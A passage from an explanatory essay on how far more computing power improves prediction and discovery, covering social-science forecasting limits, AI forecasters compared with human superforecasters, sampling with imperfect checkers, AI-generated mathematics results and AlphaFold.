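
He contrasts this with the "social physics" of Auguste Comte, a 19th-century French philosopher. Comte gave up the search for ultimate causes and looked instead for laws that describe which things occur together and in what order, and for a theory to organise them. When Quételet used the name "social physics" for his statistics, which Comte thought lacked such a theory, Comte coined the word "sociology" to set his own project apart.

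Machine learning finds descriptive regularities like these, but Pardo-Guerra argues that people often present them as the knowledge of causes that Laplace's demon would have. A model may predict how many people from a neighbourhood will go to prison without showing why they do. He thinks machine learning is therefore closest to the work of Quételet, who found stable patterns but had no theory to explain them. He gives three reasons why more computation won't change this.

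One reason lives and societies are hard to predict is that social categories are unstable. People, unlike electrons, often react to how they are classified. If a school labels a pupil as likely to fail, the label may change how the teachers and the pupil behave. The Lucas critique of economic models similarly rests on people changing their behaviour. Categories such as class and race also mean different things in different countries and periods, so a model trained on one set of records may not apply elsewhere.

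Prediction is also limited because the meaning of data depends on its context. When people label examples for a model to learn from, they have to decide what counts as a professional manner, for instance, and the model learns their judgement as if it were fact. A billion social-media posts come from even more varied circumstances than a thousand, so collecting more of them doesn't remove the problem.

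Last, Pardo-Guerra separates information from knowledge. Shannon's theory of communication measures information without regard to meaning. But knowledge, in Pardo-Guerra's view, depends on a community that can judge what a claim means and whether to accept it. A machine that printed random text for long enough would eventually produce a revolutionary sociology paper, but a reader who came across it probably wouldn't recognise its importance, because the paper's importance depends on what other researchers know and make of it.

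The arguments about context and knowledge are mainly about understanding, and they don't limit how high R² can be. A model that predicted births almost perfectly would be useful to a maternity hospital even if nobody could explain how it worked. These arguments matter more for research that aims to explain society, where someone has to decide which patterns are important. The argument about categories does affect prediction, because a model that was accurate last year may fail once people have changed. How much this matters depends on how quickly people change, and Pardo-Guerra gives no figures for that.

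### Poor measurement or a real limit?

The opposing view is that lives look unpredictable because researchers measure them badly and can rarely experiment on them. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, argue that claims about predictability are "entirely conditional on information sets". The Challenge showed only what people could predict from one survey with the methods of 2017, not what they could predict with better questions, medical records or genetic data, which the organisers had removed for privacy. Yan and Rahal divide the reducible error into weaknesses of the model, poor measurement of the outcome, and poor or missing measurement of its causes. Nobody can know when all of these have been eliminated, so nobody can prove that the remaining error is pure chance.

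That is logically correct, but it also makes the optimistic view impossible to refute, because a defender can always say that the decisive variable is still missing. Even so, some tests could make one side more plausible.

Yan and Rahal suggest changing the information a model receives and measuring how much its predictions improve. The Dutch researchers did this when they added the register model's predictions to their survey model. F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.68 for the people with both kinds of data, so at least some of the earlier error was reducible. If health records, genes and social networks each brought a similar gain, there would be a strong case that poor measurement limits prediction. If each new source added less than the one before and accuracy levelled off, chance would be a more likely explanation.

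Researchers could also use data collected closer to the outcome. If events like the death of Bella's father cause most of the errors, predictions from age 14 data should be much better than predictions from age 9 data. If the main problem is crude questions like the one Hennessey answered, asking the same questions later would help less.

The most direct test of predictability is to run the same history several times. Nobody can do this with a life, but Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts did it with a small market in a 2006 experiment. They randomly divided about 14,000 visitors to a music website into separate groups. In several of these groups, people could see what others in their own group had downloaded. All the groups had the same songs and the same kind of listeners, but different songs became hits in different groups. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely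 did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere. A forecaster couldn't have predicted which songs would become hits in which group, even with better measurements of the songs or the listeners at the start.

Such experiments are rare because randomising most of what shapes a life would be unethical or too expensive. More freedom to experiment would help people learn what causes what, such as whether a smaller class improves grades. But an experiment usually measures an average effect, and knowing that average precisely would not have revealed that Charles was about to move to the basement.

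Repeating a prediction task over many years would provide the most useful evidence about Pardo-Guerra's unstable categories. The Dutch registers make this possible, because researchers can train a model on one group of people and test it on later ones. Accuracy will probably fall as habits change. If retraining on recent data restores it, computing power can help models keep up with changing categories through regular retraining. If each new model is soon out of date, or if predictions fail mainly where people know about them and react, more computing power won't solve the problem.

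## Do AI forecasters of world events improve with more computing power?

Unlike a sociologist predicting teenagers' grades from records made at age nine, people who forecast elections, wars and oil prices can use news up to the day they submit a forecast, and they often find out within months how well they did. In 2024, language models were clearly worse than the best human forecasters on such questions, but they now roughly match them. More computing power and better methods both contributed to the improvement, and a recent set of experiments helps to separate their effects.

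### Scoring a probability

Suppose a forecaster gives a ceasefire an 80% chance and it doesn't happen. She wasn't exactly wrong, since she gave that outcome a 20% chance. Researchers therefore judge forecasters over many questions, usually by their average Brier score:

Brier score = (f − o)².

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the ceasefire happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

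If the ceasefire has an 80% chance, a forecast of 80% scores 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 on average. Forecasts of 95% and 60% would average 0.18 and 0.20, so a forecaster does best by giving her honest estimate. Even a perfect forecaster can't average less than 0.16 here, because the outcome is still uncertain when its probability is known (irreducible error). This minimum varies between questions, so two people's scores are comparable only if they answered the same questions or someone has adjusted for difficulty.

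Some results use the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √average Brier score). A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50, and one with perfect foresight scores 100.

### How a language model makes a forecast

In the simplest method, a language model reads a question and gives a probability. The model has no information about recent events unless it is given the news, so most of the leading systems search for news first. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, describes two of these systems. The AI company xAI gave its Grok model the question, a search tool and a way to run calculations, then averaged eight forecasts. The forecasting company Cassi AI built a longer process, which splits the question into parts, searches for articles on each part and discards irrelevant or outdated ones. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews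 their reasoning and gives the final probability.

In *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) built a system that rewrites a short summary, which he calls a belief state, after every search. The summary contains the current probability, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. The model can take up to ten steps before it has to submit a forecast.

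One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would show the "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one trial, the model's estimate started at 50% and fell to 5% after it read that attempts to rename places usually fail. The estimate rose to 65% when the model found President Trump's order renaming the Gulf of Mexico and saw that Google Maps had already changed the label. After several fruitless searches, the model learned that WorldAtlas uses fixed images, which the site rarely updates, and submitted a forecast of 28%. The site didn't change the name in time. In the other four trials, the model missed the detail about the images.

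Because trials differ this much, Murphy runs five and averages their forecasts. He averages the logarithms of the odds, which gives confident forecasts more weight than a plain average would. For example, forecasts of 90% and 50% are odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 1. His method combines them into odds of √(9 × 1) = 3 to 1, or 75%, whereas a plain average would be 70%.

The last step is calibration, which corrects a habit of being too confident or too cautious. If events that the system rated at 90% have happened only 80% of the time, it can lower future forecasts of 90% to 80%. A common method, Platt scaling, uses the formula

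logit(p′) = a × logit(p) + b,

where p is the original forecast, p′ is the corrected one, and logit is the logarithm of the odds. The developer fits a and b to questions whose answers are already known.

### From a clear loss to likely parity

The best-known comparison of AI with human forecasters is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Every two weeks, the institute releases hundreds of new yes-or-no questions about the future, so no model can have seen the answers during training. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from regularly updated statistics, such as whether protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. The other half are "market" questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, which come from forecasting websites and from prediction markets, where people bet on events.

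For *ForecastBench*, Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) recruited 39 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, to answer 200 questions in 2024. Each spent nine days on 20 randomly chosen questions, first working alone and then discussing them with the others. The researchers scored the group's median forecast. They also surveyed 500 members of the public, whose median score of 0.121 was about as good as the best language model's.

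| Results | Best AI system | Superforecasters | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paper | 0.122 (0.099–0.146) | 0.096 (0.076–0.116) | Brier score |
| October 2025 | 0.101 | 0.081 | Brier score, adjusted for difficulty |
| April 2026 | 67.9 (66.9–69.0) | 70.9 (69.2–72.7) | Brier Index, adjusted for difficulty |

The brackets give confidence intervals. The intervals in the first row overlap, but everyone answered the same questions, and a question-by-question comparison showed that the superforecasters were clearly ahead (p < 0.001). Newer models have answered none of the superforecasters' questions, so the later comparisons depend on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty.

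In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for the leading system, Cassi's, was 0.41, so a gap at least as large as the observed one would often arise by chance if the two were equally accurate. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none, and the Institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but a search found no results from it.

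The timing fits earlier trends fairly well. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) extrapolated the models' scores and projected parity in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

AI systems then competed live against people in the summer Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament on a forecasting website. They came first, second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Metaculus forecasters had given AI only a 15% chance of winning, as Scott Alexander reported in July in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

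A single cup has only about 50 questions, so luck matters a lot. An AI system from the start-up Preseen came third in the spring cup, behind two people, but was around 40th partway through the summer cup. The human entrants also weren't necessarily the world's best. Still, the cup and ForecastBench results together make it hard to argue that the best AI forecasters are far behind the best people on short-term questions.

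### Where the improvement came from

Karger and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a Brier score about 0.028 lower (lower is better), slightly more than the gap between the best model and the superforecasters. Extrapolating from this trend, they expected a model to match superforecasters at about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

That is weak evidence for a law. The correlation of −0.67 was only just significant (p = 0.046), and those two numbers imply a sample of about nine models. The confidence interval for the compute needed to reach parity ran from 9.7 × 10^25 to 8.7 × 10^28 FLOP, a factor of almost 900. If training compute grew fivefold a year, it would take more than four years to cover that range. As with other measures of AI progress, the correlation also includes the effect of any better methods and data that came with the added compute.

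Murphy's experiments are more informative about inference compute and method. He changed one part of his system at a time and compared the results on 400 ForecastBench questions. For scale, superforecasters led the best AI system by three index points in April 2026.

| Change to the system | Gain in Brier Index points |
|---|---|
| Five trials instead of one | 1.2 |
| Five trials instead of three | 0.2–0.3 |
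| Keeping a belief state | 3.0 |
| Searching step by step instead of all at once | 3.8 |
| Searching the web at all | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of the smaller Gemini 3 Flash | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of Kimi, another weaker model | 3.0 |
| Calibration | No significant overall gain |

Repeated trials are the purest use of extra inference compute, because the method stays the same. As with simulated survey respondents, averaging cancels random errors but not shared ones. For a plain average of K independent trials, the expected Brier score is

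B + V/K,

where B is the part that all trials share and V is the random variation between them. Going from one trial to five removes four-fifths of V. If that is worth 1.2 index points, the whole of V is worth about 1.5. The formula then predicts a gain of 0.2 from three trials to five, close to what Murphy measured. An unlimited number of trials would therefore add only about 0.3 to the score from five, and would improve on a single trial by about half as much as the belief state did.

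In this comparison, ideas helped more than repetition, but the methods that helped most also use computation. The step-by-step search can take ten steps, while searching all at once sends five queries, so some of its 3.8-point gain may come from doing more work. All of that gain came from dataset questions. On market questions, searching all at once did slightly better, though the difference wasn't significant. The belief state helped with both kinds. Murphy's abstract also lists calibration among the significant gains, but his detailed results show a significant overall gain from it only for a much simpler system.

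Retrieval brings in information that reasoning alone can't produce. But Karger and colleagues found that giving 2024 models recent news articles didn't improve their forecasts. Newer models may be better at judging what they read, and a system like Murphy's can choose its next search after seeing the results of the last one.

Developers can also train a model specifically to forecast. Murphy cites a study in which a 32-billion-parameter model trained on questions that had already resolved had a 27% better Brier score than a 235-billion-parameter model without this training. The larger model's size didn't make up for the lack of forecasting training, although that training also uses computing power.

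Good methods still need a strong base model. Alexander cites a Metaculus estimate that a specialised forecasting system is worth about nine months of progress in general-purpose models. By that estimate, someone could get the same accuracy by waiting nine months instead of building the system. Jeffrey Liang, who won the summer cup, says he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his entry. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. He could spend so little because AI companies had already spent huge sums training the language models that such forecasters use.

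Computing power may also replace some human judgement. A forecaster who works with Preseen argues in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* that people often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long. A language model can do a week of human research in half an hour. For one question in a forecasting cup, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents. If much of what looks like good judgement is a shortcut around tedious research, extra computation can make up for a lack of judgement.

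It is unclear how much more AI forecasters can improve. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because people are already near the limit set by irreducible error. Alexander disagrees with them on most things but hasn't found a decisive answer to this argument. The results so far can't settle the question because AI forecasters have only just reached the human level. If their scores stop improving while their computing power keeps growing, that will suggest Kapoor and Narayanan are right.

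### Doubts about the comparison

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by human superforecasters, objected to the parity claim within weeks. Its main complaint, in *Not So Fast*, is that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with forecasts that people made once, in July 2024, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives. The Institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age.

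Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest here, overstates how independently the superforecasters worked when it describes them as working "largely alone". Karger and colleagues had them discuss their forecasts for about half of the nine days. A group's median forecast is also usually more accurate than those of most of its members, so the AI systems were held to a higher standard than the accuracy of a typical superforecaster. But a team that updates its forecasts for months might well do better than the 2024 group, and measuring the difference would require a new contest.

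Another objection is that AI forecasters may just repeat the market price. The top entries on ForecastBench receive the price from about ten days before the forecast is due. Bastani and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen, and that it submitted the exact price for 26 of 122 questions. A forecaster that just repeats the price scores well when the market is accurate, but it can't help someone whose question has no market.

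*The Copier Line* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer Dominus, calculates what an entrant would score by submitting every market price unchanged. In August 2026 this was 70.9 on the index for market questions, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi. Of 527 entries with enough answered questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. ForecastBench's own test models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, so they would have scored higher by copying it exactly.

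Dominus also tested Cassi and the superforecasters separately, without that allowance, and both beat the market. Cassi's Brier score was 0.022 better than the market price's (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040), and the superforecasters' was 0.017 better (0.002 to 0.035). Dominus considers these separate tests fair because other people had singled out the two beforehand. That seems right for the superforecasters, who were the comparison group from the start. But Cassi attracted attention because it already led on market questions, so its result is partly due to selecting the leader. The human forecasters had also seen the prices, and some mentioned them in their explanations, so access to prices alone can't explain how Cassi caught up with the humans.

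*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the small forecasting firm Vaticinus Research, uses a different test. The researchers combined each model's forecast with the market price and measured how much more probability the combination gave to what happened than the price alone did. The improvement was about 0.1%, and it hadn't grown between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5. For 23 superforecasters, it was about 9%, though that figure comes from a single round. AI systems that did their own research seemed to add a little more than plain models, but the difference was too fragile to rely on.

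Both analyses are by little-known authors, so the results need independent checking, which is possible because ForecastBench publishes its data. Bastani and colleagues found that models without access to market prices were improving quickly, by 0.036 Brier points a year. If the two analyses hold up, more training may have brought models' forecasts closer to the market's without yet adding information that market prices lack.

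Murphy also found that none of the leading entries he tested from other people was significantly better than the market price on market questions. His own system was significantly better, by 3.7 index points, but he tested it on past events. He blocked later information from the searches but estimates that about 1.5% of it still got through, so a live test would be more convincing.

Betting results give mixed evidence. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, which would be hard to do by copying market prices. But Murphy cites an experiment in which six leading models traded with real money and most lost, with losses on Kalshi of 16% to 31%. People also hear more about big winners than about those who lost money. Speed may explain some of the profits, since AI can search hundreds of markets for mistakes that a person wouldn't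 have time to find.

### Questions that tournaments can't score yet

The summer cup covered about four months, and the first ForecastBench results counted only forecasts of up to 180 days. ForecastBench's organisers also ask for forecasts up to ten years ahead, but nobody can score the ten-year forecasts from 2024 until 2034, when the models that made them will be long out of date.

Skill at short-term forecasting might also help over somewhat longer periods. The Hindustan Times article cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead, but the study concerned people and covered less than a year. A forecaster at Mantic, another AI forecasting start-up, thinks human judgement is still better than AI over periods of years, but nobody has been able to test this properly.

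Long-range questions are often hard to define. Alexander asked FutureSearch's AI system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a 7% chance. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she read the question. The agreement is reassuring, but all three could share the same mistaken assumptions. According to FutureSearch's answer, nobody routinely counts colds across the American population, so even in 2040 it may be unclear whether the rate has halved.

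We can learn little about a forecaster from a one-off event. Alexander also asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. If there is no treaty, their Brier scores will be 0.0001 and 0.0005, a difference too small to show much about which system understood the politics better. With ordinary questions, researchers can pool hundreds of unlikely events and count how many happen, but it is unclear which events to group with this treaty.

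Governments often need to know what would happen if they adopted a policy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show cause and effect. For example, a weak economy might help the opposition win an election and then continue afterwards. A forecaster could therefore correctly expect a weak economy after an opposition victory, even if the victory didn't cause it.

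Computing power could help forecasters tell causes from coincidences. A forecaster can estimate the outcome for every combination of the relevant factors, then compare cases that differ only in who wins an election. Ten yes-or-no factors give 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, too many for a human team but manageable for an AI system. A person or an AI system still has to pick the right ten factors. Since nobody can rerun an election to check the answer, the Institute is using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the results. Success in the game would show that a system can distinguish causes from coincidences, though real societies don't have fixed rules as the game does.

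Alexander's ideal test of long-range forecasting skill is to remove all knowledge of modern events from a model and ask it to forecast them. A developer could try this by training a model only on texts written before 1950, for example, and scoring its forecasts against what happened in the following decades. But far less text survives from before 1950 than today's models are trained on, and extra computing power can't add to it. If the model forecast badly, it would be hard to tell whether the future was unpredictable or the model had been trained on too little text.

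## Which hard problems yield to more computing power?

A computer can check a mathematical proof as soon as it is written in a formal language, whereas it can take years to find out whether a long-range forecast was right. A developer can therefore have an AI system attempt the same theorem thousands of times and keep only the proofs that pass. How well this works depends on the checker as well as the number of attempts.

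### A thousand tries and a checker

Suppose a language model has a chance p of solving a problem each time it tries, and the tries are independent. The chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a single try has a 0.001 chance of being right, 1,000 tries give a 63% chance of at least one right answer. Someone then has to find that answer among nearly a thousand wrong ones.

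Suppose a model produces about 100 right answers and 99,900 wrong ones in 100,000 tries, and a checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. The checker would accept about 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted answers would be right. Ten times as many tries would produce about ten times as many right and wrong answers, so the share would still be about 9%.

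Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this. If a program submits one of its accepted answers at random, the chance that it submits a right answer after N tries is

S = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N),

where a is the chance that a try is both right and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all. As N grows, S approaches a/s and can't go higher. For p = 0.001, the formula gives:

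| Wrong answers the checker accepts | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 61% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 43% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 6% | 9% | 9% |

The checker matters more than anything else at 10,000 tries, but at 100 tries the first three checkers are almost equally good, so a developer with a small budget might not notice the difference. A better model also helps. A model that is right one time in ten can reach 92% even with the worst checker in the table.

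In practice, the tries are not independent, and neither are the checker's mistakes. Iyengar reports that a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, solves problems from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten tries. The real figure is 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. With enough tries, the model finds a right answer to 98% of the problems, but its most frequent answer is right for only about 43%. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) describes the same gap and reports that the accuracy of the usual ways of choosing an answer levels off at around 100 tries. Adding more AI judges doesn't necessarily help, since a third of the wrong answers in one of Iyengar's tests fooled at least six of the eight judges.

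Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this problem in programming, where the checker is usually a set of tests. They ran the accepted programs through much more thorough tests and found that weaker models had more often written faulty programs that passed the original tests. Some weak models couldn't have matched a single try by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries. When faulty programs carried a penalty, the best number of tries was often below ten and sometimes zero. Problems that take many tries tend to be harder, so a program that passes late is more likely to be faulty.

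Proof checkers are the exception because they should never accept a wrong proof, and if they reject a correct one, the model can try again.

### From checking cases to finding proofs

Mathematicians have used computers in proofs for half a century. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. They showed that the smallest counterexample would have to contain one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, and a computer spent more than 1,000 hours ruling these out. Many mathematicians were uneasy about a proof that nobody could check by hand. In 2005, Georges Gonthier announced a version that proof-checking software had verified.

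In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether it is possible to colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. It is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. There are about 10^2355 ways to colour 7,825 numbers, far too many to try, so the researchers used symmetry and logic to reduce the problem to roughly a trillion cases. A supercomputer worked through them in two days and produced a 200-terabyte proof. The proof is correct, but it doesn't explain what is special about 7,825.

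In both projects, people found the idea that made the problem small enough for a computer. Developers now also use language models to look for such ideas.

The best public test of how much spending on computing helps AI models solve hard problems is a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 unsolved ones as especially difficult and interesting. Each model must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

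In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra had solved two of the 68 problems and four other leading models had solved none. Epoch then made more attempts with Astra, most with larger budgets. It spent over $220,000 in total, about eleven times the roughly $20,000 spent on the original test, and Astra solved five problems instead of two.

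The return was so low because most attempts went to problems that Astra never solved. On the five problems it did solve, 14 out of 20 attempts succeeded. It solved one of these in all six attempts, at a cost of between $47 and $271 each. On the other problems, all 172 attempts failed. If those problems were all equally hard, which they surely aren't, this record would suggest a less than 2% chance of success per attempt. At the average cost of an attempt, each further solution would then cost more than $60,000.

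Requiring Lean makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics. An OpenAI model's disproof of another Erdős conjecture took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the human-readable version could cite.

Despite these failures, AI can solve some of the problems. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release. OpenAI used a different, unreleased model, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from more computing power per problem and how much from a better model.

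### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI gave that model about 4,000 problems and on 6 October published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the average result took about as much computing power as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately.

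One day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on it. The company revised another 14, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked through 30 manuscripts in his field. Only seven struck him as relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

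On 29 November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of OpenAI's main results have a Lean proof. People still have to check the rest. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't estimate the model's chance of solving a new problem.

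Lean makes it easy to check whether a proof is correct. But as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters.

### New concepts, or known ones applied widely?

Mathematicians disagree about how much of this is conceptual progress. The best evidence of new ideas is the 18-page disproof concerning Erdős's unit-distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A mathematician quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* credited the model with "original ingenious ideas". OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* claims that the result has inspired further work. But the proof relied on a deep theorem that was already known, so part of the achievement was applying it successfully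 where nobody else had.

The ten results that OpenAI announced for Astra in August are weaker evidence. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had said that nobody had made progress on the main results for at least a decade. The company had made a worse mistake in October 2025, when one of its managers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. According to SoylentNews, the model had found published solutions that Bloom had missed.

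Sometimes the hard part is choosing the question. After OpenAI announced the August results, people gave two older models one of the problems, about whether a certain kind of infinite group exists, and both solved it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* concludes that the barrier is often just asking the right question and giving the model time. Framing a question in a new way is also conceptual progress, and models may be starting to contribute to it. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model came up with some of the October problems itself, because the problems were so specific or went against what experts believed. According to Infobae, OpenAI didn't respond when Scientific American asked about this.

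It is even harder to divide the credit for OpenAI's September solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI said its model found the solution in about 88 hours and took another 17 to formalise and verify it. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data, used their ideas and then spent about $15 million on computing power. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) notes that OpenAI denies this. The dispute leaves it unclear whether the model came up with the key concepts itself or used computing power to finish a solution based on other people's.

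Some mathematicians worry that fast answers will leave fewer new concepts for others to use. A mathematician quoted by Information Age found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Terence Tao, in a passage reproduced by Willison (2026), warns that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can now trigger a huge AI effort to solve it before the original project reaches its potential. Researchers often develop new methods while they are stuck, so if a problem is solved early, the field could miss some of those methods. It's too soon to say how much it would lose, since mathematicians have had only weeks to read the October manuscripts. So far, most of the achievements they have described look like new combinations of known tools, found faster and more broadly than people can manage.

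### Two ways to compute a protein's shape

Biologists have used two kinds of computation to find the shape that a protein's chain of amino acids folds into. One is physical simulation, which calculates the forces between the atoms, moves every atom a tiny distance and repeats. Each step covers about 2.5 millionths of a billionth of a second, so a protein that folds in a thousandth of a second takes 400 billion steps to simulate.

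In 2011, D. E. Shaw Research reported that it had simulated the folding of 12 small proteins, none with more than about 80 amino acids, on Anton, a supercomputer it had designed for such simulations. Anton could simulate roughly ten millionths of a second per day. At that rate, a protein that takes a full second to fold would have taken about 270 years to simulate.

AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how it folds. DeepMind trained the version that won an international contest in 2020 on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over five decades. It also used huge databases of protein sequences from different species. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one is often accompanied by a mutation in the other, so the sequences contain clues about which parts of the chain lie close together. Biologists had discovered this connection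 years before AlphaFold.

DeepMind trained the system for a few weeks on hardware equivalent to 100 to 200 graphics processors, which was modest even then. About two-thirds of its predictions in the contest were roughly as accurate as laboratory measurements. The contest also tested the predictions well, because the organisers kept the measured structures secret until the teams had submitted their entries.

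This success depended on data that cost far more than the computing power. Structural biologists put the cost of determining a structure at around $100,000, or about $17 billion for the training set. Other teams in the contest could use the same public databases and did much worse, so DeepMind's network design clearly mattered also, though the company had more computing power than most of its rivals. Simulation is still useful for studying how a protein folds and moves, because there is far less data on that for a network to learn from.

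### Must insights come one at a time?

Some people think that discovery has a core that extra computing power can't speed up. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, bases this argument on Amdahl's law, a formula for how much faster a program runs on many processors:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

Here s is the share of the work that has to happen in sequence, and N is the number of processors. If s is 10%, ten processors make the program 5.3 times faster, 100 make it 9.2 times faster, and no number of processors can make it more than ten times faster.

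In Liang's argument, AI agents take the place of the processors. They can share out routine work such as running tests and analysing data, but each new insight depends on understanding the results of the previous one. Liang assumes, without measuring it, that routine work makes up 90% of science and insight 10%. With that split, a project that would take ten years still takes at least one. Liang uses this to explain an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. Ten years fits the limit exactly, but five years would require insight to make up no more than 5% of the work.

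The limit also assumes that AI can't speed up the insights. Liang concedes that an AI system could fit a year of serial thought into a few days if it thought 100 times faster than a person. If AI makes the serial part u times faster, the limit becomes u/s. With s at 10% and u at 10, the limit is 100-fold instead of tenfold.

Parallel work can also speed up a discovery that needs several insights in order. If a discovery takes five insights and a researcher has a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding the next one each day, she would need 5,000 days on average, or nearly 14 years, working alone. A thousand AI agents with the same daily chance would find each insight in about a day and a half on average, and all five in about eight days. This works only if the agents can recognise the right insight, which again requires a checker. It also fails if the daily chance is practically zero. The agents that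 tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT could easily check their results, but they still ran out of useful ideas.

The mathematics results are evidence against the premise, at least where a proof checker is available. Astra solved an open Erdős problem in about 16 hours. Liang accepts that AI might be able to explore and check its own work in mathematics, but doubts that it can in fields that depend on taste or judgement. Liang thinks the argument is more likely to fail eventually because AI systems learn to learn during a task, which would leave fewer decisions for people.

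The strongest case for this limit is the time experiments take, which doesn't depend on insight. Cells take time to grow, and a clinical trial may have to follow patients for years. If such waiting makes up 10% of a project's time, faster AI can speed the project up at most tenfold, unless someone finds a way to do without the experiment.

### AI systems that do alignment research

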